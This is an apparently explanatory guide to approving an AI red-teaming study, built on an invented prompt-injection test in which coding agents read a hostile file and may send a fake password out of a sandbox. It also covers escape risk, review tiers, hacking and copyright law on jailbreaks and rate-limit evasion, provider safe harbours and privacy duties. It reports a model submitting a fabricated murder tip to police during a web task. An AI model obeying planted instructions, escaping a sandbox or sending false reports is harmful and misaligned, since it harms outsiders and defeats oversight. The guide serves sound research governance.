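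A security office writing these rules alone would probably concentrate on break-ins. But harm from an AI system can depend on context, as the essay points out, and a discriminatory answer or false advice from an apparent authority may involve no technical flaw. TechRadar reported that one of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police. A rule against entering other people's computers might not have covered that, so the rules should also restrict whom an agent may contact.

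The invented team's first draft of its scope statement reads:

> The team may give the registered programming job to coding agents built on the three registered models, for up to 660 runs, in sandboxes created for this study. The agents may use any ordinary method of completing the job. Outside their sandboxes, they may contact only the three providers' model services and the team's collection address. They may not test, enter or use any other system, including one they discover during a run.

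This statement allows an agent to obey the hostile file and send the fake password to the team's address. The study counts these events, so the security staff need to know about them beforehand, or they may halt the study when one happens. The statement does not allow an agent to use a login key it finds on its rented machine to open the university's cloud account, even if only to finish the job.

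The draft doesn't make clear whether an agent may download a software package from a public library. This is an ordinary method that programmers use every day, but it involves contacting a system that isn't on the list. The ambiguity matters because TechRadar's list of outsiders affected in 2026 includes a security vendor and 14 other systems that installed a malicious package from PyPI, the public library for the programming language Python. The team could put copies of the packages it expects the agents to need inside the sandbox and add a sentence to the draft forbidding any other source. If an agent tries the public library anyway, the team records the attempt as an outside contact and the named contact decides whether the run may continue.

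### Permissions that match the attacker

A test with narrower permissions can reveal less about what a determined attacker could do. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) complain in *AI Security Priorities* that organisations often restrict what red teams may do, and so gain a false sense of security. They propose standard specifications for the team's size, resources and permissions for each type of adversary, from persistent criminal or other non-state groups (OC3) to the best-resourced nation-states (OC5). A team playing an OC5 attacker might receive an employee's login, physical access to buildings and full knowledge of the system's design.

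The proposal concerns attacks on AI companies, mainly to steal their models, and nobody has yet turned it into a standard. Its principle still applies to smaller studies. The adversary in the invented study is a stranger who can place one file where an agent will read it. The team therefore needs permission to plant that file, but not to alter the agent's tools or the programmer's instructions. If an approver grants the team fewer permissions than the adversary would have, the team should report this as a limit on its findings.

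### Assessing the risk before the first run

The risk assessment covers who could be harmed, how severe and how likely the harm is, what risk remains once the controls are in place, and who accepts that risk. Below are possible main entries for the invented study. Their ratings are judgements, and reviewers may dispute them.

| Possible harm | Who bears it | Before controls | Main control | What remains |
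|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent enters a stranger's system | The system's owner and users | Severe, possible | The sandbox blocks all unlisted addresses | A fault in the block that nobody has noticed |
| The mock company's name matches a real firm's | The real firm | Moderate, possible | The team searches for the name and uses web addresses reserved for testing | A small firm that the search missed |
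| An agent runs up large charges | The university | Minor, likely | A spending cap on each key | Charges up to the cap |
| Someone copies the hostile file and uses it | People who use coding agents | Moderate, unlikely | Only team members can open it | A careless or dishonest team member |

Likelihood is the hardest part to judge, because it grows with the number of runs, just as an attacker's chance of success does. Suppose that each run had a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching a stranger's system. Over 660 independent runs, the chance of at least one such event would be

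$$1-(1-0.001)^{660} \approx 48\%.$$

The chance of an escape would have to be no more than about 1 in 66,000 per run to keep the total chance below 1%. The 60 exploratory runs can't show that, because even if none of them led to an escape, the team could rule out only rates above about 5% with 95% confidence. The reviewers' confidence therefore has to come mainly from checks on the sandbox.

In practice the runs aren't independent. If the team copies one faulty sandbox 20 times, all 20 agents have the same way out.

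The person who accepts the remaining risk should have authority over whatever the study might harm. The university can accept the risk of a wasted budget, but it can't consent on behalf of a stranger whose server an agent might enter. According to TechRadar, none of the outsiders affected in the 2026 incidents was training or evaluating an agent at the time. The team should reduce the risk to such people until the approver would be willing to defend it to them, and cancel the study if it can't. Who must approve the risk depends on its size. In a university, the head of information security could decide on a study like this one, but a vice-president for research should decide if an agent could seriously harm outsiders.

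Runs can share one risk assessment if they use the same model, tools, instructions and sandbox, since these determine the risk. The invented study uses three models, but the team can still write a single assessment if it assumes that every agent is as capable as the strongest of the three. The assessment must consider all 660 runs together, since a risk that looks negligible for one run may be unacceptable for the whole study.

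The team needs a new assessment when one of those features changes, or when an event shows that the old one was wrong. An update that makes a model better at hacking would count, and so would an exploratory run in which an agent found an unexpected route out. Replacing the fake password with a real one would also require a new assessment, even if nothing else changed.

### Who should review it

| Reviewer | Strongest on | May miss | Interest that could sway the decision |
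|---|---|---|---|
| Internal security office | The university's networks, accounts and past incidents | Harm from what a model writes, or distress among testers | Fear of blame, or pressure from a well-funded department |
| Ethics board | Consent, welfare and information about people | A network route that lets an agent out | The university's reputation |
| Outside reviewer | AI agents and current attacks, if the team chooses well | Local systems and rules | Fees, future contracts or friendship with the team |

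The invented study needs the security office most, because its worst outcome is a technical escape. An ethics board might decide that a study without participants is outside its remit, but the team should leave that decision to the board. Similarly, when 51 people acted as red-teamers in a NIST pilot programme of AI evaluations, NIST's Research Protections Office reviewed the red-team exercise as a separate protocol from the programme's other tests, the AI Research Center reports.

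Outside reviewers can be more candid than colleagues, and The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the US agencies encourage operators to have independent auditors examine their controls. However, outsiders may still depend on the developer for money, access or information, and a confidentiality agreement may stop them from publishing an objection. The packet should therefore state who chose the reviewer and who is paying. Gekker and colleagues give a good example of such a disclosure. Three of them work for Irregular, a company that sells red-teaming to AI developers, and they acknowledge that their recommendations could increase its business. The research institute RAND gave this statement to the paper's peer reviewers before they began.

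When reviewers disagree, an unresolved objection within a reviewer's own field should be enough to stop the study. The approver shouldn't average the reviewers' opinions, because an ethics board's approval doesn't make up for an open network route.

### Delay, gatekeeping and tiers of review

Many independent researchers distrust approval, with some reason. A committee can take so long that the model version a team planned to test is no longer available. An institution can also use safety as an excuse to refuse a study that might embarrass it or a company that funds it. Even a fair approver influences the results by deciding which methods to allow. Sinha and colleagues observe that the usage policies of leading model providers often don't protect good-faith security research, so a researcher may complete every form and still risk losing her account. Their evidence, which concerns policies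 and published papers, doesn't show how many studies approval has delayed or prevented. A count would be difficult because abandoned studies leave few records.

The complaint is strongest for tests that could hardly hurt anyone. It is weaker for agents with tools, since the strangers they might reach have no other representative before the test begins. Review can take account of this difference if its depth depends on the possible harm. NIST already grades security techniques in this way, with minimal risk for reading documents and settings, moderate risk for scanning a network and high risk for trying to break in. A university could adapt the idea to AI studies:

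| Tier | Typical study | Who approves | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompts to a chat model without tools, where the answers would not be dangerous or illegal to hold | A trained colleague outside the team | Two working days, after which the team may start |
| 2 | Agents with tools, in a sandbox with a short list of outside connections | The head of information security, with the ethics board where the study affects people | Ten working days, after which a senior official must explain the delay |
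| 3 | Agents with reduced safeguards, tests on live systems, or hacking tasks with any route to the internet | A senior leader, after an outside review | Agreed for each study; silence never counts as approval |

The time limits are examples, and an institution with few qualified reviewers might need longer ones. The invented study belongs in tier 2 because its agents have tools.

Tiers shorten the wait but don't prevent unfair refusals. To guard against those, the approver should have to give written reasons that refer to a specific harm, and the team should be able to appeal to someone with no stake in the findings. Possible embarrassment to the university or a company shouldn't be a valid reason. Sinha and colleagues also describe authorisation as an exchange in which the red team stays within the agreed limits, and the host offers reasonable legal protection and permits publication after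 a grace period. A host that demands the limits but won't allow publication is asking the team to give up its independence.

A researcher without an institution may have nobody to approve her study. She could ask a university laboratory or a non-profit organisation to do it, and keep the study small enough for it to review properly. For a tier 1 study, a competent colleague would be enough. If she wants to release hacking agents near the open internet and no organisation will take responsibility, she should choose a safer design.

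## Permission from the law, the model provider and the cloud host

The packet has a separate permissions page because the university's signatures don't cover the model providers or the cloud host. The page lists the owner of each system an agent will use and what that owner has allowed.

One company cannot consent for another. Suppose a model provider agrees in writing that the team may attack its model. During a run, the agent downloads a missing software package from a public registry, copies some code from GitHub, and looks up an error message on a stranger's website. The provider's agreement doesn't cover any of these visits, because the provider doesn't own those systems. The downloads may still be lawful, since the owners offer them to everyone on their own terms. But if the agent found a password in the copied code and used it to log in to an account, only the account's owner could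 have consented to that.

The same limit appears in the terms of GitHub's bug bounty, a programme that rewards outsiders for reporting flaws. GitHub promises not to take legal action over accidental or good-faith breaches of its policy, but that promise doesn't bind other companies. If a flaw affects another company, GitHub may share details with it only if they don't identify the researcher and the company has first committed not to sue.

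### Unauthorised access in US law

The main American statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, which covers anyone who accesses a computer without authorisation or exceeds the access they have. The government can prosecute some violations, and the computer's owner can sue. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) warn in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that an AI developer could sue researchers under the CFAA for using its model in a way it didn't intend. They add that the legal analysis of attacks on AI models is complicated.

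Breaking a usage rule may not make access unauthorised. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that a police officer had not exceeded his authorised access when he searched a database he was entitled to use, even though he did so for a forbidden purpose. By analogy, a paying customer who sends a model forbidden prompts has a better defence than someone who breaks into another customer's account. However, the case did not involve AI, and a provider could still sue the customer for breach of contract.

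Legal claims are a real enough risk to affect researchers. Longpre and colleagues report that security researchers have faced action under the CFAA, and that OpenAI accused the New York Times of hacking when the newspaper's research into OpenAI's model became part of a lawsuit between them.

In 2022 the US Justice Department announced that federal prosecutors should not charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) for good-faith security research. Its policy describes such research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results mainly to improve security. The policy doesn't prevent a company from suing, and a later administration could change it without Congress.

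The policy may also leave out much AI research. Ilona Cohen, chief legal and policy officer of HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other organisations, told CyberScoop that the policy doesn't necessarily apply to all of it (*HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*, 2026). For example, a researcher who checks whether a chatbot gives worse advice to women is not looking for a security flaw in the usual sense. The invented study is closer to what the policy describes, because an agent that leaks passwords has an obvious security flaw.

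### The UK statute and its proposed reform

The British equivalent is the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, which is meant to secure computer material against unauthorised access or modification. Its basic offence requires a person to know that the access is unauthorised, and the main CFAA offences require intent. An unforeseen escape would therefore be harder to prosecute than a deliberate break-in. The team's position would be weaker if it had known about an open route to the internet and carried on, and weaker still if it had watched an agent enter a stranger's server and let it continue. The law is unsettled on how courts will treat decisions that an agent makes by itself, so the packet should rely on consent and a secure sandbox, with legal defences as a last resort.

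The UK's Computer Misuse Act contains no general defence for good-faith research. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, promised to add one for people who find and report vulnerabilities responsibly, according to Computing's *Government to reform Computer Misuse Act* (2025). In February the opposition was still asking for a formal review of whether researchers needed such a defence, according to the parliamentary debate on TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 18* (2026) page. Computer Weekly's *Computer Misuse Act reform to move forward in National Security Bill* reported that the government put the reform into a planned National Security Bill in May.

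The promised defence looked very narrow by then. The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* reported, citing people briefed on the plans, that the defence would cover only scanning, which means probing internet-facing systems to see what they run and where they may be weak. Researchers would have to stop as soon as they identified a vulnerability, before confirming that it was real. They would also have to do the work personally and be British nationals with a particular accreditation, which only about 300 people held. The proposals didn't address whether an AI agent's work could count as its operator's own.

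These details came from unnamed sources, and the Home Office said it was still refining the proposal. Even a much wider defence might not cover the invented study, because its agents have no reason to scan anyone's systems. Any British members of the study team should plan as though they have no defence.

Other countries offer wider legal protection. Portugal protects good-faith researchers who act only to find vulnerabilities, report them immediately and avoid harmful methods such as installing malware, according to Computer Weekly's *CYBERUK ’26* (2026). Researchers must also delete any data they obtained no later than ten days after the problem is resolved. The law allows some technical overreach if it served a legitimate purpose. That might help a researcher whose test went slightly further than she expected, but it would not obviously excuse an agent that moved through strangers' servers.

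The invented team could fall under several countries' laws at once, because the university, the cloud machines and the model providers may each be in a different country. An escaped agent could make the laws of more countries apply. The university's legal office should list the countries where the study will operate before it approves this page. Its approval is legal advice and doesn't give the team permission to use anyone's computer.

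### Copyright law and jailbreak prompts

Red-teamers in the United States also have to consider Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which generally bans circumvention, meaning getting past a technical lock that keeps people out of a copyrighted work (U.S. Copyright Office final rule, 2024). Congress wrote it to protect works such as encrypted films. Software is also a copyrighted work, so researchers worried that a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards might count as circumvention.

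Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can adopt temporary exemptions from Section 1201 of the DMCA on the Copyright Office's advice. In the 2024 round, researchers asked for an exemption to cover studies of AI "trustworthiness", including bias. Help Net Security's *GitHub lays out copyright liability changes and upcoming DMCA review for developers* (2026) reports that HackerOne, academic researchers and the Hacking Policy Council, an industry group, supported the petition. The U.S. Copyright Office's *2024 Section 1201 Registers Recommendation* (2024) treats generative AI research as a separate class. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reported that October that the request had been refused.

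The reasons for the refusal were more favourable to researchers than the result. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, the Office concluded that several common techniques do not violate section 1201 in themselves:

- using prompt injections or jailbreak prompts to get past a model's safeguards;
- opening a new account after a provider has suspended or banned the old one;
- getting round a rate limit, which caps how often a user can send requests.

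The Office thought researchers needed no exemption for these, partly because the prohibition didn't apply. The Center's article is a useful guide to the decision but not an impartial one, because the Hacking Policy Council had asked for this clarification and the article presents it as a success.

The decision leaves considerable legal risk. It concerns only section 1201, so a researcher who opens a second account after a ban may still breach the provider's terms or face a claim under the CFAA. A company can also still bring a section 1201 claim, though the researcher could cite the Office's reasoning in her defence. The Center warns that breaking encryption or digital rights management (the locks on copyrighted files) probably remains unlawful when the purpose of the research is not security. A researcher who decrypts part of an image model's software to investigate suspected bias therefore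 has less protection than someone looking for a security flaw in the same software, because security research already has an exemption.

The U.S. Copyright Office published its proposals for a new round of exemptions on 28 October 2026 (*Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). It plans to recommend renewing every existing exemption, including the security exemption, except the one for repairing medical devices. It has sorted the proposals for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes. Supporters must send evidence by 7 December 2026 and opponents by 22 February 2027, with replies due on 22 March. Renewed exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030.

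None of this affects the invented study, which ends in January 2027. The study should need no exemption in any case, because the team wrote the hostile file itself, the agents read it in the team's own sandbox, and nobody has to decrypt anything.

### What model providers have allowed

The provider's terms of service may forbid a test even if no statute does. Providers usually also have a usage policy, which lists what customers may and may not do with a model. Breaking that policy breaks the terms of service, and the provider can respond by closing the account or suing.

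Longpre and colleagues examined the policies of seven developers in early 2024: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. They found that the terms for popular systems prohibited much of the work red-teamers do, including jailbreaks. Some developers had a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test in good faith and follow stated rules. But most of these promises covered only conventional security problems, such as getting into another user's account. A policy brief on their study, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, concluded that none of the seven offered comprehensive protection.

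Enforcement was also unpredictable. To the researchers' knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, Midjourney most often. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was showing that its image generator reproduced copyrighted material. It also blocked credit cards and e-mail addresses, which made accounts difficult to replace. The researchers withheld most other cases to protect people's identities, so readers can't check how common suspensions were or whether the companies had good reasons.

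CyberScoop found that, as of January 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic still kept fairly tight control over outside security research.

| Date | Provider | Position on outside testing |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | OpenAI | Safe harbour extended to academic research on model safety, with unclear limits; users could appeal against enforcement |
| March 2024 | Anthropic | Safe harbour for conventional security only; the company alone decided what was good faith; no appeals process that the researchers could find |
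| March 2024 | Google | A bug bounty, and some explanation of enforcement to users; no appeals process that the researchers could find |
| January 2026 | OpenAI | A network of outside testers whom the company vets, selects and commissions; a separate programme open to applications on safety and misuse |
| January 2026 | Anthropic | Testers may do only what is needed to prove a reportable vulnerability, must not take or delete data, and must coordinate publication with the company |

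Providers can change their terms at any time. The invented team should save a dated copy of each provider's terms of service, usage policy and vulnerability policy when it applies for permission, then check the current versions for changes on the first morning of testing.

A vulnerability policy may not cover a study like this one. Anthropic's policy, for example, limits testers to the minimum needed to prove that a flaw exists. If an agent leaks the fake password on the third run, the flaw is proved, but the team needs 100 runs in each combination to estimate how often it happens. A company with such a policy could therefore regard the other 97 runs as a breach of it. The ban on taking data could also be a problem, because success in this study means that a password leaves the sandbox. The password is fake and goes to the team's own address, but the team should get the provider to confirm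 in writing that this is acceptable.

A request for permission can describe the test without revealing the attack. The team could tell each provider that its agents will read files containing malicious instructions, that the only secrets are fake, and that it plans about 220 runs on that provider's model (200 registered runs and a third of the 60 exploratory ones). The request doesn't have to include the hostile file, which the provider could use to block the attack before testing. If a provider insists on seeing the file, the team should either refuse, or agree and report that condition with the results. The team should also check for any confidentiality clause that would let the provider delay or prevent publication.

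Written permission also reduces the risk of a suspension partway through the study. A provider's automated monitoring could flag twenty agents reading the same malicious instructions as a coordinated attack. If the provider closed the account after 90 of the 200 registered runs, the comparison would be incomplete. Opening another account to finish the work would not violate section 1201, in the Copyright Office's view, but it would probably break the provider's terms and would damage the team's claim to good faith. A separate account for the study, which the provider knows about and can connect to a named person, makes a mistaken suspension less likely and easier to reverse. It also keeps a suspension from affecting colleagues who use the same models for other work.

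If a provider refuses permission, the team should leave its model out and report the omission. It should do the same if the provider doesn't reply, because silence isn't consent. The team could instead use a model whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download, and run it on its own machines. Researchers then don't need an account that a provider could close, which Longpre and colleagues mention as one reason for the popularity of Meta's Llama models among red-teamers. The replacement model would still come with a licence, and the team would have to amend the registration and carry out a new risk assessment.

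### What the cloud host can permit

In 2025, the published security-testing rules of Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud generally let customers attack their own rented machines without giving notice, although Amazon limited this to a list of services. All three required customers to keep their tests away from other customers' systems. Amazon and Microsoft also banned ordinary customers from flooding a service with traffic to see whether it would fail, but had separate procedures for simulating such attacks.

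Rules like these mainly cover tests that target the rented machines. In the invented study, the agents work on rented machines, but the team is testing a model on another company's computers. A rule that lets customers break into their own machines doesn't clearly cover this, and it certainly doesn't let them use those machines to attack someone else.

If the cloud host also supplies the model, as large hosts do for many commercial models, the model's developer may impose its own usage policy on top of the host's. Permission to test a rented machine would probably not include permission to attack a model offered through the same account. Before asking for permission, the team has to find out which company receives its prompts and whose terms apply to them.

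For the invented study, the team should ask the host whether its rules allow agents to process malicious instructions on rented machines, whether it objects to the machines sending out a fake password, and what traffic would make it shut a machine down. The host's abuse staff can't tell from outside that a password is fake, so twenty machines sending password-like text to one address may look like theft, and the host could reasonably stop them all.

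### The safe-harbour proposal of 2024

Asking each company for permission separately is slow, and a company can use its discretion against researchers it dislikes. Longpre and colleagues therefore proposed two standing commitments for developers. The first is a legal commitment not to sue researchers who follow the developer's vulnerability policy, and to treat their work as authorised under the CFAA. The developer would also bring no section 1201 claim against them, waive any terms that forbid the research, and make their good faith known if somebody else sued. The company would not be the sole judge of whether a researcher had acted in good faith.

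The second commitment, which the researchers call technical, concerns access to the model, because a promise not to sue does not stop a developer from suspending a researcher's account. The developer would make reasonable efforts not to penalise good-faith researchers, offer a transparent appeal to anyone it suspended, and reinstate anyone suspended by mistake. It could also let universities or non-profit organisations decide which researchers deserve access. Each organisation would issue access keys to its own researchers and be responsible for any misuse of those keys. Longpre and colleagues compare this to the University of Michigan's role as intermediary for research on Meta's social media data.

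Both commitments would cover research into any behaviour that a usage policy prohibits, such as hate speech, as well as conventional security research. Before publication, OpenAI read an early draft of the proposal and responded by extending its safe harbour to academic research on model safety.

The proposal has limits that its writers acknowledge. A company can waive its own right to sue, but it can't protect anyone from criminal charges, and some images are illegal to generate even in a test. Developers might also choose only a few friendly universities as intermediaries and leave out their critics.

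### HackerOne's framework of 2026

HackerOne turned part of this idea into standard wording on 20 January 2026 with its voluntary Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. According to HackerOne (2026), companies that adopt it agree to recognise good-faith AI research as authorised, not to take legal action over it, to grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service, and to support researchers if third parties bring claims over authorised work.

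The framework covers only AI systems that the adopting company owns or controls. If a model provider adopted it and one of the invented team's agents entered a hospital's server, the hospital could still sue or call the police, and the provider's promise of support might be worth little. In its policy for security researchers, IBM similarly promises to make the researcher's authorisation known if a third party takes legal action. This could help to show good faith, but it wouldn't pay for a lawyer, and the provider's consent still wouldn't count as consent from the hospital.

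HackerOne's guide also explains that adopting the safe harbour doesn't change which systems a bug-bounty programme covers, so a company could display the badge while its coding agent remained out of scope. HackerOne turns on its older safe harbour, for conventional security research, by default in new programmes, but a company has to choose the AI version. The invented team should therefore check each provider's programme page to see whether the provider has adopted the AI version and whether the product under test is in scope, rather than assume either because the provider is a HackerOne customer.

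The guide is strongest on fairness. It says a company should not be the sole judge of good faith and may not retroactively withdraw protection from research that qualified. When a company and a researcher disagree, both should look to accepted security practice. This standard works for familiar cases, such as a tester who demands money to stay silent. It is less helpful when an agent did something its operators neither wanted nor predicted, because accepted practice for such events is only beginning to form. The guide tells researchers to clear up borderline cases before they act, and a permissions page serves that purpose.

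HackerOne sells bug bounties and AI red-teaming, so it has a commercial interest in companies adopting the framework. Standard wording still helps researchers, who would otherwise have to interpret a different promise from every company.

### Wide protection and the worry about misuse

Supporters of wide protection argue that restrictive terms deter academics rather than criminals. A criminal doesn't mind losing an account and won't publish the attack, while an academic may depend on that account for years of other work. Longpre and colleagues describe researchers who feared the response and chose milder subjects, such as text instead of images or agents' use of tools. Others showed their findings only to friends. This evidence comes from informal conversations with people who had gone ahead with safety research, so it doesn't directly cover those who gave up. The problem could therefore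 be larger than it appears, but nobody has measured it.

Providers have reason to worry that broad protection for researchers would help attackers. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon can claim to be testing whether the model will give them, and their prompts may look exactly like a researcher's. According to The Record, the British government similarly fears that a broad defence to hacking charges would give malicious people legal cover. The industry replies that Germany, France, the Netherlands, Belgium and the United States have less restrictive laws, and that none has reported difficulty prosecuting cybercriminals.

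Longpre and colleagues answer that protection should depend on conduct, which a court or company can judge afterwards. Someone who used a model's answer to hurt people would break the rules and lose the protection. This is convincing for the legal commitment, because a lawsuit happens after the event anyway, but less convincing for the promise not to suspend accounts. A person who lied about her research may get the instructions she wanted before anyone reviews her conduct and withdraws her protection.

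The two kinds of protection therefore need different conditions. Developers could offer the legal promise to anyone who follows published rules, and reserve exemption from suspension for people vetted beforehand, at least for the most dangerous subjects. The vetting requirement would disadvantage independent researchers unless some universities agreed to review outsiders' work. A university that already reviews approval packets would be well placed to do this, because the packet contains much of what a developer would want to know.

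### Invited evaluators and the EU code of practice

A researcher access programme gives selected people more than an ordinary customer gets. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a set of commitments that AI developers can sign, calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access to models, information and time. It leaves the meaning of "appropriate" largely open. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels:

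| Level | What evaluators receive | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | They can send prompts and read the output, with minimal information about the model | A minor update, or a new model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | They also see some of the model's internal workings and get substantial information | A release with a significant jump in ability |
| AL3 | They have full access to the model's internal workings, can retrain it and get comprehensive information | A step change in ability, or a release that depends on the results |

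Charnock and colleagues believe that these correspond to three standards in the code: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes. The code does not define the standards so precisely.

Deeper access can reveal abilities that prompts alone miss, but it also creates risks for the developer. Evaluators who can retrain a model, or study the filters around it, might learn how to defeat its safeguards, and a dishonest evaluator could use a version without refusals to plan a cyberattack. Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage these risks with measures common in other industries, such as temporary accounts, activity logs and confidentiality agreements. Evaluators are often short of time as well as access. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week to evaluate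 Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The code is mainly relevant to evaluators who work with a developer on the most capable models. The invented team is only a customer testing released products, so it has even less access than AL1 evaluators, who may see a model before release and without some of its filters. Having the filters in place suits this study, because it tests how the product behaves when a programmer uses it. But Charnock and colleagues point out that rate limits can stop ordinary customers from collecting enough data for a statistically significant result. With 20 agents working at once, the team could easily reach such a limit, so it should ask each provider to raise it.

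### The permissions page for the invented study

Once the companies have replied, the page could read as follows. The dates are as fictional as the study.

| Owner | What it permits | Record | What the team still may not do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three model providers | About 220 runs each, with malicious instructions and a fake password, through one account for the study and up to 20 at a time | A letter from each provider, the last dated 18 December 2026; copies of all terms, checked again on 11 January 2027 | Contact other systems, use another customer's data, or open a new account after a suspension |
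| Cloud host | Running the agents on machines the university rents, and sending the fake password to the collection address | Testing rules copied on 4 January 2027, with the host's written answers to the team's questions | Touch other customers' machines or the service that issues login keys |
| University computing department | Receiving the fake password on a server it owns | Signature of the head of department, 5 January 2027 | Collect any real password |
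| Public package registry | Ordinary downloads by the team before the study | The registry's public terms, copied on 4 January 2027 | Let agents download or upload anything |
| Code-hosting sites | Nothing, because the study doesn't need them | None | Let agents visit them |
| Owners of all other systems | Nothing, because the team can't ask them all | None | Let agents contact them for any reason |

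Reviewers should compare the table with the scope statement, which allows agents to contact only the providers' model services and the collection address. The two are consistent because the team downloads the packages itself before the first run.

The letters should come from people with authority to make the promise. An engineer's friendly reply may not bind the model provider, and the provider's enforcement staff may never see it. Each letter should also state when the permission ends, whom to contact about a suspension, and whether the company will preserve its logs if something goes wrong.

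No letter can fill the last row, so the team has to make sure that the agents have no way to reach those systems.

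## Privacy and the people a study can affect

A system's owner can permit a test of the system, but can't consent for the people whose details it holds or for strangers who receive an agent's messages. The privacy and ethics assessment covers these people. In it, the team traces personal data (information about an identifiable living person) through every stage of the study and considers who could be harmed even if no data is leaked.

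### Where personal data can appear

| Stage | Reviewer's question | Usual control |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Does any prompt name or describe a real person? | Invented people |
| Planted files | Did the team write the files from scratch? | Synthetic records |
| Model outputs | Could the model reveal or guess something private about a real person? | Redaction before anyone outside the team reads the outputs |
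| Memorised training data | Might the attack make the model recite text from its training? | An automatic scan for names, addresses and telephone numbers |
| Logs | Do the logs hold more than the analysis or an investigation would need? | Minimisation (collecting only what the purpose requires), access limits and a deletion date |
| Provider's stored copies | How long does the provider keep prompts and replies, and who there can read them? | Written retention terms |
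| Data met by accident | What will the team do if an agent opens a real person's records? | A closed sandbox and a written procedure |

Synthetic records are the strongest of these controls because they contain no real people's data to expose. But an invented e-mail address at a popular service may belong to somebody, and an agent might write to it. The reserved web addresses in the team's risk assessment, such as example.com, avoid this problem.

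Removing names from a real company's files is a weaker control, since a job title and a start date may be enough to identify someone. European law calls such data pseudonymised if somebody holds the information needed to link them back to a person. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), a ruling by the EU's top court means the same data can be personal for one organisation but not for an independent recipient with no realistic way to identify anyone. A university that shares redacted logs with another laboratory may therefore still have data protection duties that the laboratory doesn't.

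The team can't control what a model memorised in training. If a model produces a name and telephone number, they may be accurate, out of date or made up, and nobody should ring the number to check.

Deleting the team's own logs does not delete the provider's copies. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that in September 2026 Anthropic introduced an option for business customers that combines zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse. A study that must use real records should ask for similar terms. The invented study's prompts contain only fake records, so ordinary retention does little harm, and the provider's copies would be useful independent evidence if an agent misbehaved.

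### Impact assessments under European law

The EU's main law on personal data is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). It requires a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. The regulation's examples include large-scale use of sensitive data, such as health records, and large-scale systematic monitoring of public places. The UK has kept a similar requirement.

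*Necessity of a data protection impact assessment*, a guide by the lawyer Thomas Helbing, explains that a team has to decide early whether its study requires such an assessment, and record the decision even if the answer is no. The guide refers to nine criteria for judging the risk, including sensitive data, large scale, vulnerable people and new technology. European regulators generally expect an assessment when a project meets two of them.

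The invented study falls below the threshold because its records are synthetic, so a dated page of reasons is enough. Suppose instead that the team tested a hospital's chatbot with 50,000 real messages from patients. The study would need an assessment, with at least four parts:

- **Description.** What the team will do with the messages, and why.
- **Necessity and proportionality.** Why invented messages, or 500 real ones, would not answer the question.
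- **Risks to people.** For example, a patient's employer might learn of an illness.
- **Measures.** Removing names, keeping the model on the hospital's own machines and deleting the messages afterwards.

Helbing's companion guide, *Carrying Out a Data Protection Impact Assessment*, stresses that the team must judge risks from the patients' side, not its own. A leak that does little harm to the university could lead to a patient losing her job. The team rates each risk by severity and likelihood, chooses measures to reduce it, then rates it again as if those measures were in place. If a high risk remains, the team must consult the data protection authority before starting the study.

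An assessment covers planned processing. A team that gives hacking agents a route to the internet can foresee that they may open real records by accident, so its assessment should cover that possibility too.

### When ethics review applies

In the United States, the federal rule on research with people, known as the Common Rule, applies to research that a participating federal agency conducts, supports or regulates. Many universities apply similar standards to their other research. HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), published by the US Department of Health and Human Services, defines a human subject as a living individual about whom a researcher does either of the following (the definition also covers biological samples):

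- obtains information by intervening or interacting with the person, and then uses, studies or analyses it;
- "obtains, uses, studies, analyzes, or generates" private information that is identifiable.

Private information includes behaviour that people reasonably expect nobody to observe or record. It also includes details they gave for a specific purpose and don't expect to be made public, such as a medical record. The information is identifiable if the researcher knows or can easily find out whose it is.

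The invented study probably has no human subjects, because it collects information about software. It would have human subjects if the team hired 20 programmers to write hostile files and compared their results, or if it gave the agents real staff e-mails. A study that asks a model to infer a named person's illness from her shopping could also count, because of the word "generates".

This definition doesn't cover people who are affected by the software but aren't being studied. For example, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police. The model was making up and performing tasks on randomly selected web pages on 18 July 2026, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. On a page about an unsolved murder, it found a form for tips and wrote that it recalled seeing someone nearby who matched the description.

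Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. The model left the name and contact fields blank, according to *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* in the Greek outlet reporter.gr. The police found no sign of unauthorised access to their systems, according to *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* in Hindustan Times.

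A spam filter kept the tip from investigators. If the tip had reached them, they might have wasted days or questioned an innocent person who happened to fit the description.

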